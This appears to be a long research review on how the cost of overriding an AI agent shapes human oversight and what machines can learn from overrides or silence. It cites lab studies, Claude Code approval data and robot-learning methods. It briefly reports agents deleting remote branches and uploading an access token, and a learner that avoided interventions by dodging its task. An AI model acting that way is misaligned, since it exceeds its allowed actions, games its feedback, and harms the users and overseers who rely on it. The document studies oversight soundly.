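People may also want to decide for themselves, regardless of how it affects the result. For *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They asked each participant how willing they were to delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did.

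People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that distrust of algorithms was not the main reason they kept decisions for themselves. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be a general preference for making one's own decisions. Overconfidence of the kind Agarwal and colleagues found is a possible alternative explanation, since people can hear that an agent does better on average and still believe that they would outperform it.

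Freundt, Herz and Kopp tried to remove that kind of ambiguity by separating the value people place on choosing from any benefit the choice brings them. Most of their participants valued choosing for its own sake, but a significant minority disliked it. A group can therefore value control on average even when some of its members would pay to avoid making a decision.

In the booking assistant example, a taste for choosing offsets part of the fee. If the traveller values choosing her own flight at €3, she will pay a €10 fee to switch to a flight she prefers by €8, because she gains €11 in total. Without that taste, she would switch only to a flight she prefers by more than €10. Someone who dislikes choosing would need an even larger gap.

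How much people insist on control also depends on how much thinking it demands. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) varied that demand directly. Its 674 participants, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, faced 16 investment problems, such as choosing between a guaranteed $2 and an even chance of $4 or $1. In each problem, a participant could pay 25 cents to have her own choice carried out or let "Pat" choose for free. Pat was another worker who had made the most common choices in an earlier round. Participants knew this, but not what Pat had chosen.

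One group had already chosen an option in every problem, and the experimenters carried out that choice if they kept control. Keeping control therefore took almost no thought, and these participants gave it up 31% of the time. A second group had also worked through the problems before but had to choose again, and they gave up control 46% of the time. So even a cursory second look at a familiar problem raised the rate by 15 points. A third group, who were seeing the problems for the first time and had to choose an option if they kept control, gave it up 55% of the time.

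This experiment provides the cleanest evidence here that the effort of deciding changes whether people decide, because the 25-cent fee was the same throughout and no group knew more than another about what Pat would do. Dykstra and colleagues repeated it in several forms with another 2,027 people. When a random draw replaced Pat, fewer people gave up control, but the rate still rose from 21% to 36% when keeping control required consideration. When participants could see Pat's choice, the rate rose from 60% to 68%. Participants were 17 points less willing to hand over to someone who had made unusual choices, so they weighed the likely quality of the result as well as the effort.

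Time alone may not explain the effect. Participants with experience of the problems took about as long over the whole study whether they had to pick again (17.0 minutes) or not (17.5 minutes). That comparison is weak, though, because handing over more decisions saves time. Dykstra and colleagues did not try to rule out time as an explanation, and they suggest varying how long stepping in takes in future work.

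These results suggest that people do prefer to keep control, but that this preference is fairly easy to outweigh. When keeping control took no further thought, people paid a 25-cent fee to do so 69% of the time. Having to consider an unfamiliar choice reduced that to 45%, even though the fee was the same.

This differs from overseeing an AI agent in two ways. First, Pat is a person, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants treated human and AI agents differently. Second, participants decided who would choose before anything had happened, whereas the traveller who changes a 6:10 flight has already delegated and is reacting to a particular booking. Someone reluctant to delegate might later watch the agent closely, or might accept its choices with resignation.

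### Stepping in while an agent works

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people do after they delegate. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. They chose half of the tasks themselves, and the other half came from a standard set that included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

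On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. The total of 1,476 human steps reported for the whole collection is about three times what these averages imply, so the overall rate of intervention is uncertain.

People stepped in for different reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as when the agent set a location filter before finishing a product search or repeated the same failed action. Others stepped in to add a preference they had not stated, and several realised only while watching that they had left out a detail such as the brand of toothpaste. People also helped the agent past drop-down menus and captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, especially where a mistake might be impossible to undo.

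That last group fits an account based on costs particularly well, because when an error would be costly or impossible to reverse, it is easiest to override the machine before the error happens. The unstated preferences show that monitoring can also help a person learn what she wants. The two-stage rule leaves out this benefit because it describes someone who already knows what she wants and looks only to find out what the machine did.

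Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles. "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in, "takeover" users stepped in late and finished the task themselves, "hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent, and "collaborative" users made short corrections earlier and gave control back. The study had 20 participants and the sorting method was set in advance to produce four groups, so these styles are better read as descriptions than as established types. Still, people using the same agent on the same standard tasks differed widely in how much they stepped in, and a single value of m or c for everyone would not capture that variation.

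Interventions were also hard to predict from the state of the task. *The Cost of Human Intervention in AI Delegation* describes language models trained to predict, at each step, whether the person would step in. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, but so was a rule that always predicts no intervention, because people rarely step in. The model did better than the rule on timing, where the rule scores zero.

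They then built an agent that asks for input only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the first study, and rated it 36.8% higher on average than the first study's participants had rated the earlier agent. The new agent probably reduced the burden of being asked, but the comparison was not randomised, and the ratings do not show whether people caught more or fewer errors.

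### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Coding agents provide evidence from far more users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The company's later article gives an acceptance rate of 97%. Its later trial with paid testers is better evidence of such fatigue than either rate.

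Users can also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic names two ways: a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools but must be configured for each new capability, and a setting that skips every permission check, which needs no upkeep but offers no protection. Many small requests can therefore lead people to avoid the prompts entirely rather than answer each one a little less carefully. Anthropic's internal incident log contains examples of what can go wrong: agents deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, and in one case uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

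Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Blockchain News, covering the study, reports that this share rises to over 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions. It also reports that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction.

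These trends make experienced users seem both more trusting and more vigilant. Anthropic explains them as a change in how people supervise: they stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and intervene when they need to. This is plausible given the time each approach takes. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them bad, and a careful look at each approval request takes ten seconds. Approving every action takes the user nearly 17 minutes. Letting the agent run takes her eight: three minutes watching its progress and five undoing the bad action. Her m falls by more than her c rises. But if the bad action had deleted her only copy of a file, she could not have repaired the damage in five minutes, and checking beforehand would have been better.

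Users can interrupt more often after switching to automatic approval even if they object to exactly the same actions as before. A user who approves actions manually can stop a bad one by refusing the request, but once approval is automatic, the only way to stop it is to interrupt.

Longer turns would also raise the rate. If each action has a 1% chance of being one the user wants to stop, a turn of five actions has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one such action, and a turn of ten has a 9.6% chance. Anthropic reports that turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This doesn't establish how much a typical turn grew, or whether experienced users have longer turns than beginners.

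More interruptions therefore need not mean more intervention overall. If users refuse 7% of requests, and refusals are independent, a turn with only two requests has about a 13.5% chance of containing a refusal. A user who stops refusing requests and instead interrupts in 9% of turns would correct the agent less often than before. The two rates come from different data, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Measuring the overall change would require counting refusals, interruptions and the bad actions that nobody stopped for the same users.

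Experienced users may also have differed from occasional users from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the trend may come from people finding the settings and changing them to match a preference they already had. The Decoder mentions more ambitious tasks and a steadily improving product as further influences, and interprets the data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* connects the extra interruptions with complex tasks, which would fit users who save their attention for the work most likely to go wrong.

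Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than they could handle, which resembles the under-delegation in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments. It cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, that figure measures how long a task would take a human, not how long the agent runs, so it isn't directly comparable with a 45-minute turn. Users may also have good reason to want more than a 50% success rate before they stop watching. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the agents.

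### A drug alert that was hard to override

Hospitals have deliberately made some software harder to override. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial of one such attempt, well before the current generation of AI. The software followed a fixed rule and did not learn. It blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two together can cause dangerous bleeding, and it left clinicians only a narrow way around the block.

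The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either this alert or a control group. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block was highly effective at changing what clinicians ordered. The desired response followed 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block, compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group.

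The trial stopped early, after about six months, because four patients who needed immediate treatment received it late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The preference gap, as the term was used for the booking assistant, was usually negative, meaning that the software's refusal was the better decision. For these four patients the gap was large and positive, but the high override cost delayed their clinicians too.

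When people already know about the errors, a fee deters only the less valuable corrections. But a procedure that takes time does harm through delay, which is worst for the patients with the most urgent need. The burden of overriding then rises with the value of doing so, and the procedure can hold up the corrections that matter most.

The trial compared the block with usual practice rather than with a milder form of the same warning. Some clinicians may have dropped their orders because the alert warned them of a danger, not because it was hard to override, so the 44-point difference cannot all be attributed to override cost. The outcome also measures compliance, and although not reordering was usually right, a count of desired responses could not by itself identify the cases where it was wrong.

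### Which costs the studies changed

| Study | What differed between the groups or conditions | Whether the cost of stepping in was the thing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for deciding alone | No, only the reward for paying it |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Whether people saw the AI's assessment | No, only the likely value of checking |
| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf | AI or human agent, type of task | No |
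| Dykstra and colleagues | Whether keeping control required considering the choice | Yes, before any delegation and with a human delegate |
| Guo and colleagues | Nothing, in the recorded sessions | No |
| Anthropic, on experience with Claude Code | Nothing; users differed in experience | No |
| Strom and colleagues | Near-block on a drug order | Yes, together with a warning |

The two-stage rule's most distinctive prediction is that a small rise in the override fee can make people stop checking altogether. This remains untested because none of these studies varies m and c separately for people overseeing an AI agent. A test would have to record both whether people opened the agent's work and whether they changed it.

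The test would also need several levels of cost. Dykstra and colleagues show that people give up more decisions when deciding takes more thought, but they don't show whether people's willingness to decide declines steadily or drops at some threshold. For the booking assistant, an experimenter could vary the reading time and the change fee independently, plant errors of €5 and €50, and let travellers keep what they save. If the rule is right, each person should stop opening bookings once the fee passes a certain level.

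The experiments also don't test whether people will accept a higher cost today because they expect the system to serve them better next time, or whether they will keep doing so once it has started to improve. In the photograph and fact-checking tasks, the system did not learn from participants' corrections, and Pat's choices were fixed before anyone decided whether to accept them.

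## What an override, or its absence, tells the machine

How much a booking assistant can learn from a correction depends on what the change costs the traveller. If the airline begins to charge €50 for changes, fewer travellers will change a 6:10 a.m. flight, whether or not they mind early departures. A change then becomes stronger evidence that a traveller minds, and keeping the flight becomes weaker evidence that they don't. We assume for now that the assistant knows the fee, since a wrong figure causes separate errors.

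### From a threshold to a probability

Under the two-stage rule, a traveller who has opened a booking overrides it whenever G exceeds c. If she followed the rule perfectly, an override would prove that G was above c, and silence would prove that it wasn't. People are less regular than that. She may misjudge how tired an early start will leave her, or be in a hurry that evening. A standard way to allow for this is to add a random error to her comparison, so that she overrides when G − c plus the error is above zero. If the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then

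P(override) = Φ(G − c)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If she has looked at the booking, she stays silent with probability 1 − Φ(G − c).

The formula measures G and c in units of her typical error. If that error is €10, a gap of €30 counts as 3 and a fee of €20 counts as 2. With amounts in euros, the formula becomes Φ((G − c)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error.

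The assistant compares two hypotheses about her by dividing the probability of what it observed under one by the probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. In the earlier example of the 6:10 flight, travellers who mind early departures were four times as likely as others to change it, so one change moved the odds that she minds them from even to 4 to 1.

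### Two travellers at three prices

Suppose a new client is equally likely to be keen or mild. Both types would prefer a later flight to the one the assistant tends to book, but the gap is 3 (€30) for the keen type and 1 (€10) for the mild type.

| Cost of a change, c | Keen type overrides | Mild type overrides | Probability of keen after an override | Probability of keen after silence | Average information |
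|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 54% | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% | 16% | 0.37 bits |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 99.9% | 49% | 0.01 bits |

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and it is also what the assistant would gain by learning for certain which type it has. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

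The average information in one booking is H of the overall override rate minus the average of H for each type's override rate. At c = 2, the client overrides half the time overall, so the first term is 1 bit. Noise leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about each type's choice, so one booking gives an average of 0.37 bits of information.

When changes are free, both types usually make them, so an override does little to distinguish the two. Silence would be nearly conclusive, but it happens on only 8% of bookings. At c = 5, an override is about 700 times as likely from the keen type as from the mild one, so a single override is close to proof of the keen type, but the assistant would wait nearly 90 bookings on average to receive one. In the meantime, it learns very little from silence. At a fee of €50, thirty silent bookings in a row lower the probability of the keen type only to about a third,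 while at €20 one silent booking lowers it to 16%.

Charging a high price for overrides reveals little on average about how strongly people care, because hardly anyone pays it, though each override that does occur reveals a strong preference.

### Where free changes teach the most

Suppose one type of client has a gap of +1, and another has a gap of −1 because the assistant's bookings suit them better than their own choices would. If changes are free, the first type overrides 84% of the time and the second 16%, and each observation gives 0.37 bits of information about which type a client is. At c = 2, the rates fall to 16% and 0.1%, and the information falls to 0.08 bits. Any charge makes the two types harder to tell apart.

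The figures match those in the table because they depend only on the difference between gap and cost, so adding the same amount to both gaps and to the cost doesn't change them. The most informative cost lies between the gaps the machine has to tell apart, and for two equally likely types with the same noise it lies halfway between them. That cost can be negative. For clients with gaps of −1 and −3, who both like what the assistant booked, the halfway point is −2, so the assistant would learn most by paying them to change their bookings.

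Whether the assistant learns more from a free override or a priced one depends on what it has to find out. If it is unclear whether the client wants a different flight at all, the assistant learns most when changes cost nothing. If she clearly wants a later flight, but it is unclear how much extra to spend on it, the assistant learns more when changes cost something. Even then, telling keen clients from mild ones is only sometimes useful, because both want the later flight at today's fares and would choose differently only if it became between €10 and €30 more expensive relative to the early one.

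When there are many possible gaps rather than two, the same reasoning puts the most informative price near the middle of the assistant's beliefs about the gap, and that price moves as the assistant learns. After a client has paid €20 for a change several times, the assistant expects them to do so again, so a higher price would be more informative. At any price, a yes-or-no observation carries at most one bit, and usually far less because of noise. If the client's typical error were €30 instead of €10, the best price for separating the keen type from the mild one would yield 0.05 bits instead of 0.37.

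### Silence from someone who may not have looked

All these figures assume that the client opened the booking. If she opens only a fraction q of them, and which ones she opens has nothing to do with how good they are, the probability of silence becomes

P(silence) = 1 − qΦ(G − c)

Suppose q is one half and c is 2. The keen type now overrides 42% of bookings and the mild type 8%. An override still favours the keen type by 5.3 to 1, since a person who changed a booking must have looked at it. The absence of an override is much weaker evidence than before. It lowers the probability of the keen type to 39%, compared with 16% when she always looks. The average information falls from 0.37 bits to 0.12.

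If the fee is high enough that the client stops checking, as €4.10 was in the earlier example, q is zero. Both types of client then stay silent on every booking, so their silence carries no information about which flight they would prefer. An assistant that still applied Φ(G − c) would become more confident with each booking that the client was the mild type, because the calculation counts each silence as a separate decision when all of them have the same cause. A record of which bookings she opened would help to distinguish those she checked and accepted from those she never checked, although she might open a booking without reading it.

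What people mean by silence also depends on how they expect it to be interpreted. Research on teaching machines by praise and criticism has examined this more closely than research on overrides. A trainer who praises good actions and ignores bad ones expresses disapproval by staying silent, while one who only criticises expresses approval. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes both kinds of trainer, and some who were simply inactive. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) found that the instructions teachers received and the interpretation of their silence both affected how useful the data were. According to the survey, telling trainers that the machine would take silence as positive or negative changed what they meant by it, and the machine performed well only if its interpretation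 matched.

An override looks less ambiguous than its absence, because the person could have let the action go ahead by doing nothing. But its meaning also depends on what else the person could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that someone who turns a robot off has also decided against correcting it or explaining what was wrong, and treats that decision as further evidence about what she wants. The machine needs to know the cost of each option to make this inference. If cancelling a flight is free and changing it costs €25, a traveller who cancels and then books elsewhere may have wanted to travel all along.

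### How MILE models the decision to take over

MILE, the robot-training method from Korkmaz and Bıyık, builds this kind of formula into the learning process. It starts with a robot that performs a task poorly and a person who can take over at any moment. In each situation s, she has in mind an action a that she would take herself. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning the total reward she can expect if she takes it. The probability that she takes over is

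Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ that she expects from the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe c as depending on the effort of intervening. If taking over is difficult, c is high and she does it only for a large difference in value. If it is free, she may do it continually.

The first two terms together are a preference gap that she predicts, because she has to act before she sees what the robot does. A robot arm cannot signal every movement and wait for approval. If it is moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, she takes over because she thinks it will break the jar. She is less likely to take over if the jar is plastic, because the damage would be smaller. When she doesn't intervene, it shows that she expected the robot to do well enough, though she may have been wrong.

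Expectations affect how people respond to a machine. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog and scored its steps on a slider. They tended to score the same step positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise. Trainers also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. The paper gives changed expectations and fatigue as possible explanations, so a fall in overrides is not clear evidence that a machine has improved.

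The robot does not know Q. To get around this, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person is a noisy expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). If π_h(a|s) is the probability that she would choose action a, then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s)

because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels out. The takeover probability now depends only on how she would act, how she expects the robot to act, and c. The method needs no separate model of her reward.

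Suppose the traveller would choose a late flight on 90% of trips and an early one on 10%. The difference in value between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. If she expects the assistant to book the early flight and c is 1, the formula gives an 81% chance that she overrides the assistant, averaged over both kinds of trip. Raising c to 3 cuts this to 19%. If c stays at 1 but she expects the late flight, the chance falls to 14%. Overrides can therefore be rare because c is high or because she expects the assistant to book the flight she usually prefers, and the assistant can't tell which from the number of overrides alone.

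MILE trains two neural networks together: a policy, which represents how the person would act, and a mental model, which represents what the person expects the robot to do. When actions are continuous movements, the training objective has two equally weighted parts. The first compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether one happened, at every moment including those without a takeover, and adjusts both networks. The second compares the policy with what the person did after taking over, and adjusts only the policy. After training, the robot follows the policy and the mental model is discarded.

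### What the MILE experiments tested

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. A trained program played the part of the human expert. After one round of 15 attempts, MILE matched or beat five other methods on every task when all were given the same number of interventions. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. The tests gave MILE an advantage, because the simulated expert decided when to step in using the same formula that MILE assumes.

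A test with a real person used a robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The robot started with a policy that could not complete the task. The person took over with a games controller when necessary, and the robot trained after every three attempts. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, or 12 attempts, while the methods that imitate corrections struggled to improve.

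The third test measured how well the formula predicts when people intervene. Ten participants aged 20 to 28 watched the arm attempt the task three times to learn roughly what to expect, then supervised it. Nobody told them how often to intervene, and they did so about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicts no intervention and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds without the formula. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and how quickly the robot adapted as adequate.

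None of these tests varied how hard it was to intervene. The researchers set c, a hyperparameter, by hand before training. They used 3 for the spacecraft, 60, 75 and 150 for the three simulated arm tasks, and 70 for the real arm. These values don't measure effort, and they can't be compared directly because the scale of the log-probabilities differs between tasks. For the same reason, the researchers adjusted the noise σ between 1 and 200. Dividing c by σ gives 3 for the spacecraft and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In the simulations, they also tuned c to keep interventions below 30%, which they considered realistic.

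Used this way, c sets how often the model predicts people will step in for any reason. With the real arm's settings, the formula gives a 24% chance of a takeover even when the person expects the robot to make the same move she would. A general reluctance to interrupt would raise c just as an awkward controller would. The user study therefore supports a model with some threshold for stepping in, but doesn't show whether that threshold depends on effort. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a slower way to take over, estimating c separately for each group, and checking whether it is higher in the slower group by about the expected amount.

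### When she steps in and what she does next

The two parts of MILE's objective correspond to two kinds of evidence in an override. The override's timing shows when the machine was doing, or was about to do, something bad enough to be worth stopping, and its content shows what the person preferred instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes this distinction for robot arms. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a difficult stretch of the task and to hand back control after it, so the takeover shows where the difficulty is and the person's movements show how to get through it.

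A machine can learn from the timing of overrides alone, even when the corrections are poor. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and learns by trial and error to avoid takeovers. In a simulated walking task on which a good reference policy scores 100, the simulated expert would itself have scored only about 20. When this expert stepped in because the robot's action was clearly worse than its own, the robot ended up scoring 103. When it stepped in at random moments, the robot scored 19, and HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, scored 12. Timing mattered much less with an expert that was excellent at walking, where the robot scored 109 with informed timing and 107 with random timing.

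The timing of overrides does not show an assistant what it should be trying to achieve. An assistant that learns only to avoid overrides may find a useless way to avoid them. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a supervisor who stopped a spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained solely to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground. To fix this, they also penalised the learner for departing from its earlier policy, which already contained some knowledge of the task, and it learned to land.

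Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor's rule is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that minimise interventions. In most of their tests, the supervisor intervened when the learner's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold B, which corresponds to c in the noise-free case. If the traveller changes a booking only when the loss exceeds €20, an assistant that costs her €19 on every trip never receives a correction. As B falls towards zero, fewer bad policies go uncorrected, and the rule becomes more informative.

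The most informative threshold for the paper's learner lies just above zero because the learner has to separate the best action, which has a gap of zero, from every worse one. In the example with keen and mild clients, a cost of 2 was more informative than a cost of zero because the assistant had something different to learn. Both clients were already known to want a change, and the assistant needed to learn how much they wanted it.

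Luo and colleagues prove a related result, an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit includes the term δε/(1 − γ), where δ is how much better the expert's action must be before she steps in, ε is how often the learned policy departs from her choices or from those of the policy she judges it by, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, a supervisor who tolerates one more euro of loss before stepping in raises the limit by one euro. The actual shortfall may not grow this much.

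Copying only the content of corrections has the opposite weakness, because corrections show how to recover from trouble but contain few examples of avoiding it. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn while a person supervised. Their method labels stretches without intervention as good enough and the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, and it copies what the driver does after taking over. HG-DAgger, which only copies the driver's actions after a takeover, needed less human driving before the car stopped colliding, 223 steps compared with 311 for their method. But the car kept weaving along the track, having learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, and its final steering was about 60% jerkier.

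The cost of overriding distorts these two kinds of evidence in different ways. Once the traveller has decided to pay a change fee, the fee is the same whether she picks the 9:40 flight or the 11:15, so it doesn't affect her choice between them. But it does affect which trips she corrects. In the earlier example, where she wants a late flight on 90% of trips and expects the assistant to book an early one, 98% of her overrides at c = 1 are changes to a late flight, because she has little reason to step in when early suits her. An assistant that simply copied her corrections would book too many late flights. To learn about the 10% of trips where she wants an early flight, it also has to use the trips she doesn't correct, and it needs the value of c to interpret them.

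Intervention costs can also change what the learner experiences during training, which the information example leaves out. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over the car and found that an intermediate level worked best. An expert that intervened at the slightest fault had to do more of the driving and kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from. A very passive expert gave the car too little correction to learn from. The best level therefore depends on the experience the learner collects, as well as on how well each override distinguishes between preferences.

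The assumption that people respond to the machine's current action may be wrong. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Compared with the best action available, the robot's action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that before takeovers, the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. People's corrections were also worse than the same kind of action in full human demonstrations, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

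These results are evidence against treating a single step without a takeover as approval of that step. Teegavarapu and colleagues list MILE's formula among the assumptions their data contradict. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves list its reliance on the current situation as a limitation, though their networks also received the three preceding time steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose instead that the probability of a takeover switches from one value to another when recent progress falls below a threshold. Simulated people who followed this rule ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. The comparison included a rule based on the current action and a random rule, but not MILE's formula. The study measured progress using a policy trained for that purpose, and this measure may not match how participants judged progress.

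Their rule has no separate term for the cost of intervening, but such a cost could explain the pattern. Taking control of a robot requires a fixed effort each time, so it may make sense to tolerate several poor actions and step in once, when the robot is clearly stuck. Alternatively, people may just need a few seconds to notice that something is wrong. Both explanations predict late overrides, but only the first predicts that they would come earlier if taking over were easier.

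## Errors from misjudging the cost of intervening

An assistant that doesn't know what a change costs the traveller can get her preferences backwards. Suppose she opens every booking, and a later flight is worth €10 more to her than the one the assistant keeps choosing, but a change costs her €20. If her typical error is €10, then G is 1 and c is 2, and she overrides with probability Φ(1 − 2), or about 16%. The assistant can infer from that rate that G − c = −1, but it can't determine G and c separately, because every pair of values with that difference produces the same rate.

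If the developer assumed that changes are free, the assistant sets c to 0 and infers a gap of −1. It concludes that she likes its bookings €10 better than her own choices, when she actually likes them €10 less. The inferred gap is too low by exactly the omitted cost, so it has the wrong sign whenever the true gap is positive but smaller than that cost.

More bookings only strengthen the mistake. Suppose the assistant considers just two possibilities, a gap of 1 and a gap of −1, and starts with even odds. As long as it assumes that changes are free, each unchanged booking multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong possibility by 5.3. After six bookings, one of which she changed, it puts the odds that she prefers its choices at about 790 to 1. She loses €10 on each early flight she keeps and €20 on each one she changes, an average of €11.60 a trip.

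Overestimating the cost causes the opposite error. If changes are free and a client prefers the assistant's bookings by €10, she also overrides 16% of them. An assistant that believes each change costs her €20 will conclude that she wants something else and may stop making bookings she liked.

Even an assistant that knows the cost can go wrong if it doesn't know how often she looks. These three clients leave the same record:

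| Preference gap G | Override cost c | Share of bookings she opens | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −€10 | €0 | 100% | 16% |
| €10 | €20 | 100% | 16% |
| €10 | €0 | 19% | 16% |

The assistant can still rank its own bookings correctly if the cost and her attention are the same for every booking. Suppose she overrides 16% of 6:10 flights and 2.3% of 7:30 flights on the same route. The first rate puts G − c at −1 and the second at −2, so the 7:30 suits her better by €10, whatever c is. The assistant may still be wrong about whether she would prefer something else entirely. This may help explain why the robots Korkmaz and Bıyık trained could improve with a cost that the researchers had set by hand.

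### From silence to approval

The inference "she did not override it, so she approved of it" needs five premises:

1. She looked at what the machine did.
2. She understood it.
3. She could still act once she had understood it.
4. She believed that an override would work.
5. Whenever she objected, the gap was larger than the cost of overriding.

If all five premises hold, she overrides every booking she objects to, so if she left a booking alone, she didn't object to it. The reasoning is valid, but each premise can be false.

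A user may archive a message with the subject "Your trip to Lisbon is booked" without opening it, because she thinks the subject line is all she needs to know.

A person may watch a system without understanding why it acts as it does. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) had 43 people drive a simulator with a speed-control system that learned from their interventions. The display could show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car went faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. Many participants wanted an explanation. If a driver doesn't intervene because she assumes the car is responding to the road ahead, her inaction doesn't mean she approves of what it learned.

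A supervisor may realize too late that she needs to intervene. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated cars and could take over at any moment. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they took control when a crash was already unavoidable. A supervisor who sees that it is too late may not bother to take over at all.

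She may doubt that an override will work. The adaptive system in the driving simulator also learned from accidental interventions, and the affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to overwrite what it had learned. A driver who has corrected a car twice without noticing a difference has little reason to try again.

The traveller with the €20 cost is a counterexample to the last premise, because she objects to every early flight but lets 84% of them pass.

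The argument also assumes that someone who objects will act at once. Zhu and colleagues observed some supervisors who noticed a car slowly going wrong and could have intervened, but waited to see whether it would recover.

Silence can still be evidence of approval, but weaker evidence than the argument suggests. Suppose each premise holds in nine out of ten cases where the traveller objects, independently of the others. She then overrides 59% of the bookings she objects to. If she objects to one booking in five, about 9% of the bookings she leaves unchanged are ones she objects to. If she objects to half of all bookings, the share is 29%. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, since a busy week makes her less likely both to look and to act in time.

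### Which objections go unrecorded

The size of the gap and the cost of the change help determine which of her objections become overrides, so the objections the assistant receives differ systematically from those it doesn't. The assistant therefore can't just estimate what fraction it receives and scale up, as it could if the missing corrections were a random sample.

Suppose the traveller can change hotels for free but pays €20 to change a flight, and in both cases the assistant's choice is €10 worse than her own. In 100 trips she changes about 84 hotels and 16 flights. An assistant that only counts overrides will infer that she cares more about hotels than flights.

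The driving system has a similar imbalance between its pedals. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system only until the driver releases the pedal, while pressing the brake switches the system off until the driver turns it back on. Because of this extra step, a driver who would like to go slightly slower may override the system less often than one who would like to go slightly faster. Drivers can also use a lever to raise or lower the set speed, and the study did not test whether the difference between the pedals affected what the system learned.

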